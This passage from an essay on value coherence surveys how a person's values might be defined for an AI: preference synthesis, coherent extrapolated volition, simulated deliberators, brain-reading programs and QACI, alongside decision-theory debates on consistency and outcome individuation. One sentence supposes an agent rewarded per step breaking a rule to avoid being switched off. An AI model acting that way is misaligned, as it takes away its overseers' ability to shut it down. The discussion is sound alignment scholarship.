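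Dai also raised the case of the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to settle his values through philosophical reflection. To respect that meta-preference, an AI would apparently have to learn to do philosophy well. Armstrong replied that his own method would most likely produce a result that MacAskill could see the point of but would find rather ad hoc.

Armstrong is content with that because he wants an adequate utility function and doesn't believe that a uniquely correct one exists. Elegant theories, such as the theory that only pleasure matters, achieve consistency by ignoring most of what people care about. He admits that his own method involves many free choices, including the scales, the weights for extreme situations and the use of a minimum for identity preferences. He hopes that most reasonable choices would avoid disaster. When he published the agenda, he gave this route to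 safe AI at least a 10% chance.

He argues in part that the synthesis includes very general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, which should steer the total away from catastrophe. He adds that even a rough approximation would help. Suppose an AI considered ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Almost anyone can tell that people would hate this, so an AI good at predicting people's preferences should predict it too.

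This is a good answer for Elif's summer. She would probably be happy either sailing or walking, so it matters little that the choice of scale decides between them. The answer is less convincing when an important preference has few others to support it. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one preference makes up for any loss on another. Depending on the scales, a world could therefore score highly even if it completely lacked something Elif cares about, such as privacy. The smoothed minimum protects against this, but only for preferences someone has classified as part of her identity.

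A utility function may be adequate in Armstrong's sense and still be bad. His method removes preferences that rest on factual errors, but if the person is cruel or bigoted, the function will reflect that. He also accepts that people need some way to judge whether the finished function is a disaster. He grants that some considerations they would use, such as a fear of worlds that look wonderful but are secretly terrible, are hard to express as partial preferences. He would keep these outside the synthesis and use them to check the result.

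## Defining a person's values by idealised reflection

A rival view to Armstrong's defines a person's values as the ones she would reach through the right kind of reflection, with her present preferences only as the starting point. People who hold this view have to describe the process of reflection, but they can leave its results open. William MacAskill wants to settle his values through philosophical reflection, even though Armstrong's method would give him an adequate utility function.

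Many ordinary judgements follow this pattern. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would make her unhappy. Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind theories that deal with such cases: a person's good must be linked to what motivates her, and her motivations are better when she is fully informed. Together they suggest that her good is what she would want if fully informed.

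Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" theories, because the fully informed version of a person advises the actual one. Henry Sidgwick suggested the idea, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it. Researchers who wanted to specify a goal for a powerful AI later took up a similar idea, and some tried to write it out as mathematics or code.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

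Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such an AI should start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition* is box B. Other cases take more extrapolation. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by what he had wanted to do, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

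Yudkowsky describes extrapolated volitions using three quantities.

- *Spread* is the extent to which the result is unpredictable. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody could say more than that.
- *Muddle* is the extent to which the result contradicts itself. Fred is muddled if he would not want a banana once he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.
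- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

*Coherence* is then strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions have little spread or muddle on the point in question and no strong disagreement counters them. It doesn't imply that any one person's volition is consistent. Yudkowsky thinks that every human is inconsistent under reflection, since we all have parts of ourselves we would change. People with cyclic preferences about jobs could still show strong coherence about not wanting the Earth destroyed.

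Coherence also depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not just on how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky would not want the AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer.

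Yudkowsky doesn't define any of this formally. He calls the three quantities ad hoc and gives no formula for them. He describes the procedure that takes Fred's brain state and returns his volition only as "something complicated", and says that labelling a procedure this way doesn't mean it returns Fred's volition. He jokes that someone could give the same label to imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoding the movement of the leaves. Within two days of writing the rules about coherence, he decided that they were better suited to a society people might choose to live in than to the AI's starting instructions. He worried that if the AI began by requiring compromise, people would have to compromise even on how to end that requirement.

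The idea can also apply to one person. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are good. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. For one person, the counterpart of Yudkowsky's coherence would be agreement among the people he or she might become.

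### A simulated person's verdict

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely defines a goal for an AI using "indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right values instead of listing them. Christiano did not think the definition was an adequate way to control an AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

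The definition has two main components. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, fitted to data such as brain scans. T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. The simulated person works with this computer for as long as she likes, then outputs a number, U, which the AI tries to maximise.

Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about the proposal, compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which has an exact definition although nobody can count them. An AI could still form reasonable beliefs about U. If we can predict that a thoughtful person would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as we do should be able to predict it too.

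Christiano's summary for an online forum, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it help explain why an AI might try to raise a number that a formula already fixes. With unlimited computing power, the simulated person can simulate worlds like the Earth, including the AI and its reasoning. She can then output a high number if the AI behaves as she thinks it should, so the AI has a reason to do what it expects her to approve of.

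The definition places no condition on her preferences and leaves it to her to make them coherent. She could have cyclic preferences, or never get round to thinking about values at all, and U would still be whatever number she output. One participant in the discussion asked why a single real number should be enough to express all the comparisons that matter, a fair question on behalf of anyone with Noor's gap between music and medicine. Christiano hoped that the number would give the simulated person detailed control. For example, she could reward the AI for replacing itself with a completely different kind of agent, perhaps one that can represent gaps.

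Much then depends on who she is and what happens to her. Participants worried that a foolish person would fail at the task, and that a capable one might go mad from isolation, amuse herself indefinitely, or gradually change her values. Christiano replied that she would probably create pleasant surroundings and a community of simulated colleagues early on. He conceded that she would also realise her situation was hypothetical, which could change her views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally. If her values turned out to be largely selfish, she might tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones.

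The model of her brain raises a similar problem. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should include hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people who have never been hungry may find it harder to sympathise with those who are. Whoever builds the model therefore decides, with each simplification, what matters in ethical thinking.

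A precise definition can also be useless to the AI that has to follow it. Suppose the formula contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the scan. T could recover the scan by trying every possibility, so U would be the same number. We would still expect the simulated person to condemn torture, but the AI could not work this out from the formula. One reply in the discussion was that the AI could use people's own ways of predicting each other, or ask them. The critic doubted that an early AI would have a usable model of a human. This doubt is weaker now that language models can readily predict what most people would say about torture, but the formula itself would still not help the AI.

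Christiano later described another idealisation in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A person answers a question and can put questions of her own to a machine, which answers exactly as she would if she had the same kind of machine. If someone asks Noor whether to take the orchestra post, she can ask the machine how she would feel about the travelling, and the imitated Noor can ask another machine about the effect on her friendships. Christiano thought this was the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment" then available, though a problematic one. The definition does not require the imitated Noors to agree, so any consistency in the final answer again comes from how Noor combines their answers.

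### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) aims to identify a person's values from the workings of their brain. Ku wrote the definition as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the physical world, detailed enough to include the workings of every adult's brain. Ku estimated that about 42% of its procedures had automated tests. Ku knew of only one step that no computer could carry out exactly, calculating Kolmogorov complexity, and suggested a finite approximation instead.

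The program first searches for the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements. This algorithm describes the person in terms of beliefs, preferences and ways of revising them, rather than neurons. Ku uses three criteria to choose between candidate algorithms.

1. The steps of the algorithm must correspond to causal processes in the brain.
2. The algorithm should compress the person's behaviour, so that a short description accounts for a lot of what she does.
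3. The algorithm should be *charitable*, which means that it should make her as coherent and as good at pursuing her ends as the evidence allows.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out that Joe always takes the food he likes least. Ku's first criterion would count against this explanation if nothing in Joe's brain corresponded to a step that reverses his preferences, and charity would count against it even if something did.

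The program then works out what the person's thoughts refer to. It starts with sensory experiences, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them through logical and causal relations. Joe's concept of cake, for instance, might refer to whatever normally causes certain sights and tastes.

The last step is to idealise her values. The program models how she might develop in response to every possible series of inputs, and aggregates the values she would have in these continuations. A continuation gets more weight if it better satisfies her higher-order criteria for deciding what to value, and less if it distorts her values in unrelated ways. Elif, who wishes she cared less about comfort, might come to enjoy hardship after a summer at sea. A head injury might also leave her indifferent to comfort, but that continuation should count for less if it left her indifferent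 to her friends too.

Christiano relies on the deliberator to achieve coherence, whereas Ku's program uses it from the start as one of the criteria for selecting an interpretation of the brain. Ku's approach is a reasonable way to interpret people, and we do much the same when we assume that a friend who contradicts herself has misspoken. But a coherent result would then be weak evidence that the person was coherent to begin with. If two algorithms matched Ruth's brain equally well, and one attributed contradictory principles about bursaries to her, the program would tend to choose the other.

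Ku concedes that the utilities in the program are only ordinal, like those for Ines's lunches. A richer scale would require preferences between lotteries. The lack of a richer scale matters when continuations disagree, for example when two equally weighted continuations of Noor rank three careers in opposite orders, with teaching music in the middle of both.

| Career | First Noor | Second Noor | Average if the middle rank scores 2.5 | Average if the middle rank scores 1.5 |
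|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching music | Middle | Middle | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Medicine | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Both numberings fit the two rankings, but teaching comes first with one and last with the other. An average would therefore have to take into account how strongly each Noor prefers one career to another.

A deeper problem is deciding what counts as a "distortion". Suppose a year in a monastery would make Elif lose interest in her friends. The monks would tell her nothing false, and afterwards she would regard the change as an insight, but today she would regard it as a loss. Her present criteria for good reflection may not settle whether the change is a distortion. The criteria she would hold after reflection might, but they depend on whether that reflection includes the year in the monastery.

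A more neutral test would reject any influence that would have worked whatever its message was. But this would also reject people's attachment to the town they were born in, which they would have formed to any other town in the same way, and which few of them consider a distortion. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are legitimate before Ku's formula can assign the weights.

Higher-order criteria may also not be enough to determine someone's values. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of Ku's proposal, one questioner argues that people's environments, especially the status games they play, strongly affect their moral views. Some of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. If Elif's friends admire unwavering loyalty to a cause, for example, she may adopt "never reconsider" as a rule for deciding what to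 value. The questioner prefers Christiano's definition in one respect, because it takes fewer positions on the nature of morality.

### A counterfactual question and answer

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a 2023 definition that refers to a real person at a real computer. Suppose a researcher named Ada saves a file containing a question, thinks for a week, and saves an answer. Leake and Persson try to define, using only mathematics, what she would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

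1. *Model the possible worlds.* They posit a countable set of world-states, a distribution over possible initial states, and a rule that gives each state a distribution over later ones. They sketch a version based on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm, including the one for our physics if there is one.
2. *Find the question.* Two large collections of data about the world, one from before Ada wrote the question and one from after, help to identify the right world and time. A program *f* then divides a world-state ω into the bits of the question, *b*, and everything else, τ, so that *f*(ω) = (*b*, τ). Another program, *g*, reassembles them. Replacing *b* with other bits *b′* gives *g*(*b′*, τ), the world in which Ada's file contained the new question. Pairs of programs count for more if they are simple and fast, and if the altered world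 shares more of its past with the original.
3. *Find the answer.* The definition searches the future of the altered world for Ada's answer. The answer carries a signature, computed from its own text and the question, that distinguishes it from other data.
4. *Evaluate the answer as mathematics.* The text "1+2" would evaluate to 3, and "hello" would evaluate to nothing. A usable answer has to evaluate to a function that gives every action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1.

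The first question could ask for a good way to score actions. Ada doesn't have to answer it within a week, because her formula receives the information needed to locate her file again. She can therefore write a formula that puts further questions to her, linking many weeks of thought.

The AI then has to combine the answers from different hypotheses about which world it is in. Suppose one answer has a weight of 80% and scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.4, while another has a weight of 20% and scores them at 0.1 and 0.8. The weighted average is 0.74 for A and 0.48 for B, so the AI chooses A. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule, which might reduce the scope for threats between scoring functions, but they don't choose between the two rules.

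They write out far more of the calculation than Yudkowsky did, but they still assume a suitable measure of simplicity, a reasonable way of turning mathematical objects into bits, and a function for computing signatures. They also assume that Ada is a good person to ask. They would like a formal guarantee that neither the AI nor the programs that search for the file could compute a signature themselves, but they don't yet have one.

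Ada's answer is always coherent in one sense, because any function that gives a number to each of the AI's finitely many actions ranks them completely and transitively. The required format guarantees this, so she could score every action by tossing coins and still meet the requirement. Whether her scores reflect consistent values depends on how she spends the week, so Leake and Persson leave that kind of coherence to the deliberator, as Christiano does.

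### Whether reflection must converge

Someone who keeps reflecting may never stop changing her values. Even if she does stop, she might have ended up with different values had she read the same books in another order.

Suppose Tomas gives generosity a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives thrift the rest. Each round of reflection makes him lean further towards whichever already weighs more, so that *w* becomes 3*w*² − 2*w*³. If he starts at 0.6, his next weights are about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and they approach 1. If he starts at 0.4, they are about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, and they approach 0. His values settle in both cases, but if his starting weight varies with his mood, an AI that scanned his brain when he felt generous would reach the opposite conclusion from one that scanned it when he felt stingy.

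Reflection might also follow a different rule. If each round moved Tomas halfway from his current weight to 0.7, he would approach 0.7 wherever he started. In general, reflection of this kind always converges to a single endpoint if every round shrinks the difference between any two starting points by at least some fixed fraction. The first rule violates this condition, since it widens the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 from 0.02 to 0.03. No theorem establishes which rule people's reflection resembles, and rationality doesn't seem to require either.

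In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, Ruth's reflection always ended, but a random choice between two equally good theories could determine whether she awarded bursaries for need or for marks. Yudkowsky similarly expects that if different possible future versions of Fred each learned enough to design an AI, they would probably design different ones. He also leaves open whether different reasonable definitions of volition would lead to the same improved definition or to different ones, each endorsed by its own standard.

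*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers a more hopeful possibility, that the right utility function stands out so clearly that even those who had settled on a worse one would eventually recognise it and move towards it. The post treats this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. It also argues that Christiano's definition partly replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has reliable intuitions.

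Ideal-adviser theories face a version of this problem within a single adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that they are unworkable. To say which life would be best for Noor, her adviser has to know what each life is like, and some experiences may teach things that can't be learned any other way. According to *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of the argument, the adviser then has two main ways to learn about the lives by living them.

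Noor could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But after forty years as a surgeon, she would not experience the orchestra as she would have without those years, so she would learn about a different life from the one she was meant to judge. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would judge each one on incomplete information, and her verdicts might conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that people can value things as they do largely because of the very limitations that full information removes.

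Gwern's main reply is that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet. A utilitarian might have to decide what to do about a bomb that goes off if and only if a certain computer program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether programs stop. If the adviser only has to be better informed than Noor, forgetting some details or experiencing a life slightly differently no longer defeats the proposal. Stephen Campbell makes a similar point in a 2006 thesis, where the adviser compares lives in pairs and uses a points system to resolve ties and cycles. People accept rough comparisons in ordinary life, even between flavours of ice cream. In another 2006 thesis, Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could judge a life by knowing the facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it.

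Given these replies, the adviser can still be a source of good advice. The replies help less if we *define* Noor's values as whatever the adviser says, because a different points system could give a different result, and there would be no independent fact to make either result wrong.

A commenter on Gwern's outline makes the better suggestion of accepting the disagreement. If some well-informed versions of Noor recommend the orchestra and others recommend medicine, then neither life is better for her and the two are incomparable. This closely fits the multi-utility representation. Suppose one course of reflection would lead Noor to value the original orchestra post at 9, the better-paid one at 9.1 and medicine at 6, while another would lead her to value them at 5, 5.1 and 8. Both versions prefer the better-paid orchestra post to the original, but they disagree about whether medicine is better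 than either. Counting one option as better only when both versions prefer it reproduces her small-improvement pattern exactly.

Idealised reflection could therefore help explain where the set of utility functions comes from. Each function would belong to a person Noor could become, and Noor would have a definite preference wherever all those people agreed. But the result depends on which courses of reflection count. If every possible way of changing her mind counts, even hypnosis or injury, then for almost any preference some version of Noor will disagree, and she will have few definite preferences left. If only one carefully chosen course counts, the gaps in her preferences may vanish. People who disagree about which changes would distort her values will therefore also disagree about which versions of her belong in the set.

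Loeb raises further difficulties about how much the adviser should know. The adviser could need several lifetimes to learn enough, and her judgements might keep changing as new information arrived. Restricting her to the science of her own day would give her a stopping point, but what is good for a person would then depend implausibly on when that person lived.

### Why the result should count

Even if reflection always led to the same conclusions, Noor might ask why she should care what her idealised self wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains that Rosati begins from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The fully informed adviser's recommendations may lack this connection. For example, Noor might be fiercely competitive and wish she weren't. A version of her with the same drives and better information would recommend the career in which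 she could beat the most rivals, and Noor could reasonably ignore the advice.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu traces this objection to the assumption that a person is identical with her current motives. On that assumption, the adviser can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also among her motives, so an adviser who shares all of Noor's motives also shares her wish to be less competitive. Yudkowsky accounts for such wishes by extrapolating towards the people we wish we were, and Ku does so by giving weight to higher-order criteria.

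This answer raises the question of which ideals to use. Noor's ideals might also change with more information, and she may have views about whether those changes should count. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before asking what his volition is. But the AI already needs some definition of what Fred wants to do that. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can start from nothing, and hopes programmers can write an initial definition good enough to find a better one.

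In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised an objection to idealisation itself, which Gwern's outline quotes. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery would make no difference. Similarly, improving Noor's reflection makes sense if it helps her discover what is valuable. But if her responses *make* things valuable, as ideal-adviser theories hold, it is unclear why her improved responses should have more authority than her current ones.

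The objection is weak in the simplest cases. Fred already wants the diamond, so learning which box contains it helps him get it, whether or not anything is valuable independently of his wants. The objection is much stronger when reflection gives someone new ends or settles a conflict that their existing ends left open. The reason to idealise then has to come from what the person wants. MacAskill wants his future reflection to guide him, so he has a reason to defer to its results that doesn't depend on any independent truth about value.

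Other people may not want their wishes extrapolated at all. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions. It shouldn't simply obey Fred when he demands something dangerous and refuses to hear why it is dangerous.

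## Which outcomes count as the same

All the views of coherence above start from a list of options, and whoever writes the list has to decide when two choices count as choosing the same thing. For example, someone who wears a coat in January and leaves it at home in July is inconsistent if the options are just "coat" and "no coat", but not if the options also include the weather.

### The last apple

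The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of the problem. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. If *x* is taking nothing, *y* is taking the first apple and *z* is taking the second, she chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} but *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}.

Her choices violate even Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions on choice. Under this condition, someone who chooses *x* and rejects *y* should not choose *y* over *x* when more options become available. Random noise doesn't explain her behaviour, because in an ordinary random utility model an extra option never makes anyone more likely to choose *y*.

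Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". On this view, we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms, including manners.

Some similar-looking examples are easier to deal with. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer who chooses fish over steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frog's legs and snails are also available. He thinks that only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and that only good restaurants cook steak well. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the menu changes only his beliefs. He wants a good steak, and we can describe that outcome without mentioning the menu.

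Expected utility theory can therefore account for the customer's choices. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, fish 6 and a bad steak 0. If he thinks the chance of a good steak is 50%, steak has an expected utility of 5 and he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises his estimate to 80%, the expected utility of steak rises to 8 and he orders steak. The dinner guest is a harder case, because any explanation of "taking the last one" has to mention what else is in the bowl.

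### Rewriting the options

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) try to reconcile the guest's choices with the standard theory by adding a list of choices that a norm forbids. For the guest, the only forbidden choice is *y* from {*x*, *y*}. A ranking then explains her choices if she always picks something it ranks at least as high as everything else the norm permits. When there is one apple, the norm permits only *x*, so her choice doesn't reveal how much she likes apples. When there are two, her choice reveals that she ranks *y* at least as high as *x* and *z*, which is consistent with her choosing *x* when there is only one.

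This method assumes that people always obey the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. In their more general method, a theorist specifies when choosing an option from one set counts as the same as choosing it from another. For the polite guest, taking an apple from a bowl with two apples might be the same as taking one from a bowl with ten, but different from taking the only apple.

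Under that description she could still be inconsistent, for example by choosing an apple over a pear when the bowl holds two apples and five pears, but a pear over an apple when it holds ten apples and five pears. But the theorist could also decide that what else was available never matters, in which case the method gives the standard test, which the polite guest fails, or that it always matters, in which case any choices pass.

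Bossert and Suzumura describe their result as a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply, convincingly, that such repairs support Sen, because to make them a theorist must already know what the guest cares about. If someone fails a consistency test, either her choices are incoherent given her concerns, or the list of options leaves out something she cares about. An observer can never completely rule out the second explanation.

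The same applies to consistency scores. Priya's purchases of fruit gave her an efficiency score of 0.8, but if she bought the ten apples for a school fair and the mixed basket for herself, she may have had no conflicting preferences. Sen grants in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012) that there are practical reasons to keep using consistency conditions, but he maintains that nobody can properly defend or interpret them without an external reference.

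### Maurice's holiday

Rewriting the options can also remove a cycle of preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore has two ways of staying at home, and he ranks his four options without a cycle:

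home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused mountaineering

If Maurice describes every option together with the one he refused, his three destinations become six options, and each of his three choices is between two options that appear in no other choice. Transitivity applies only when comparisons have an option in common, so no choices between pairs of destinations could violate it. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It also affects money pumps, because the academic could say that the contract she bought back from the dean was different from the one she started with.

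### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah gave a more general version of this argument in 2018, in which an outcome is a whole history, meaning everything an agent observes and does. For any rule of behaviour, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the rule and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the rule maximises this utility function, even if the rule is to twitch at random intervals.

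The function has to score the whole history. If the agent earned a point for each step on which it followed the rule, it might score higher by breaking the rule once to avoid being switched off and then collecting more points.

The argument also applies to objects that aren't agents. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* observes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to all others. AI Impacts accepts that coherence is therefore compatible with any behaviour and doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals.

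A utility function of this kind is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can write it down. Ordinary utility functions are useful because they summarise many choices. For example, a ranking of 100 outcomes determines 4,950 pairwise comparisons. This works only if the same outcome can appear in many different choices.

In 2019, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, contrasted preferences over momentary states of the world with preferences over whole histories. States can recur, so preferences over them can form cycles and conflict in other ways. A single state, however, may leave out much of what people value, such as keeping a promise for twenty years. Histories include the promise, but if any difference between histories can matter, Shah's problem returns.

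### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's solution, the *principle of individuation*, is to treat outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. He calls such differences *justifiers*. If it is reasonable for Maurice to care about looking like a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences are not cyclic. Otherwise it counts as one outcome, and his preferences are irrational because they form a cycle.

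Broome also suggests an alternative, the *requirement of indifference*. Maurice may distinguish as many ways of staying at home as he likes, but he must be indifferent between any two if the difference between them can't justify a preference. He then can't consistently rank one of the two above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

Under both rules, preferences can violate transitivity. But the rules conflict with the view of David Hume's followers that no preference is irrational by itself, not even Peter's preference for mouse droppings over carrots. Broome argues that decision theorists who hold this view must accept that people's choices can never be inconsistent. To keep a meaningful requirement of consistency, they would have to criticise some preferences, such as caring which holiday one turned down.

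Broome's rules would make a definition of value coherence depend on judgements about which values are reasonable. If two observers disagreed about whether it is reasonable to care about looking brave, one would find a cycle in Maurice's preferences and the other a consistent ranking.

James Dreier proposed in 1996 that Maurice's own preferences could settle the matter. His test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having refused Rome, than go mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would mean refusing mountaineering. But if he has this preference, it shows that he cares about what he refuses. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, Dreier would still count him as irrational.

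Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, but she loves cities even more, so she prefers Rome to mountaineering. But being in Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers staying at home to Rome. She therefore distinguishes visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home from visiting Rome when she couldn't. If she also prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else she refused, she fails Dreier's test, even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

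Dreier could ask about more pairs, but the number grows quickly. Three destinations give six options with refusals attached, and so 15 pairs, of which Mauricette could face only three. Ten destinations give 4,005 pairs, of which she could face 45. Mamou finds it implausible that people should have to consider all these imaginary choices before they can defend their preferences. It would be easier to ask Mauricette for her reasons, but that means relying on something other than her choices, which Sen said we must do.

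Mamou argues that decision theory assumes that a description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. A separate theory would have to explain when a description does so. Philip Pettit argues that everyday psychology already explains this by identifying the properties that motivate people, but Mamou thinks Pettit gives too little support for that claim.

Separating the two theories is sensible because consistency conditions can then rule out some combinations of preferences without condemning any single preference. But it doesn't settle how to describe the outcomes. One reasonable test is whether a description predicts other choices. If the dinner guest follows a norm about last pieces of fruit, she should also leave the last pear, and she might take the last apple when eating alone. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should be more willing to stay at home when nobody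 knows he was invited mountaineering. A distinction invented only to remove one cycle would not predict any other choices.

### A toy theorem about final states

Another way to avoid triviality is to let an agent value only the final result, so that it can't justify a detour by valuing the detour itself. Wentworth shows how this works in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, using a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn, she chooses one of four operations:

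- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation does nothing if it would take the number below 0 or above 99. Each number has a point value, but only the final number's points count.

The player can find her best moves by working backwards. Let V(*n*, *t*) be the highest score she can still get if she has the number *n* after *t* turns. After ten turns, this is just the number of points that *n* is worth. At any earlier time, it equals the highest value among the numbers she can reach with one operation. From 23, for example, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so

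V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

This is an example of a *Bellman equation*. If a table of values satisfies all these equations and has the right points for the final numbers, the player gets the best possible score by always moving to the reachable number with the highest value.

The equations don't depend on how much the player values each final number. An observer can therefore check whether the table is coherent by comparing a few entries at a time, without knowing whether the player wants a high number, a low number or exactly 37.

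Wentworth's claim that a player who follows an incoherent table doesn't maximise any utility function over final numbers is a little too strong. If every entry for the fifth turn were three points too high, the table would violate the equations, but the player would make the same moves.

A second version of the argument avoids this problem by looking only at choices. Suppose a system could keep what it has but always exchanges a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If each exchange gives it something it values more, no set of values fits its choices, just as no utility function fits the coffee drinker's cycle. Wentworth rules out the possibility that the system is indifferent among the three by assuming that it would then choose at random.

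The argument treats a carrot as the same outcome whether the system has just received it or had it all along. But if the system gets a point for each exchange, its behaviour makes sense. Wentworth acknowledges that rewards for individual steps can produce any table of values, so he limits the result to agents that plan for a distant outcome. The theorem also leaves out chance and doesn't measure how far a slightly incoherent agent falls short.

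Requiring utility to depend only on final states may not rule out any behaviour. One reader imagined a world in which the agent can never return to an earlier state and only one path leads from any state to another. Every fixed rule of behaviour is coherent in such a world. Wentworth's game becomes a world of this kind if the player writes down each move and the sheet of paper counts as part of the final state. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of moves from any starting number, and a utility function could give each sequence a different score. Without the paper, there are at most 100 final numbers to score.

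The real world is full of such records, including memories, receipts and photographs. The theorem therefore constrains only agents that care about features of the final state that they could reach in many ways, such as how much money they have. Many people also care about how they get there. Another reader gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to always act honourably. Bob might refuse to pay off his debts dishonestly, and someone who considered only his final bank balance would mistake this for incoherence.

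For AI systems, training may provide some of the missing evidence. If developers reward a system for the results of long tasks, we have reason to expect it to care about those results. But this is evidence about what that system values, and a coherence theorem can't replace it.

### When the description of the world changes

People also learn things that change the list of outcomes. Suppose Rosa wants the bats in her village church to survive. She gives a utility of 1 to their survival and 0 to their extinction. Then biologists discover that the church has two species that look almost identical. She now has four outcomes to consider: both species survive, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Her old utility function assigns no utility to the two outcomes in which only one species survives, and she could give them any utilities without violating the axioms.

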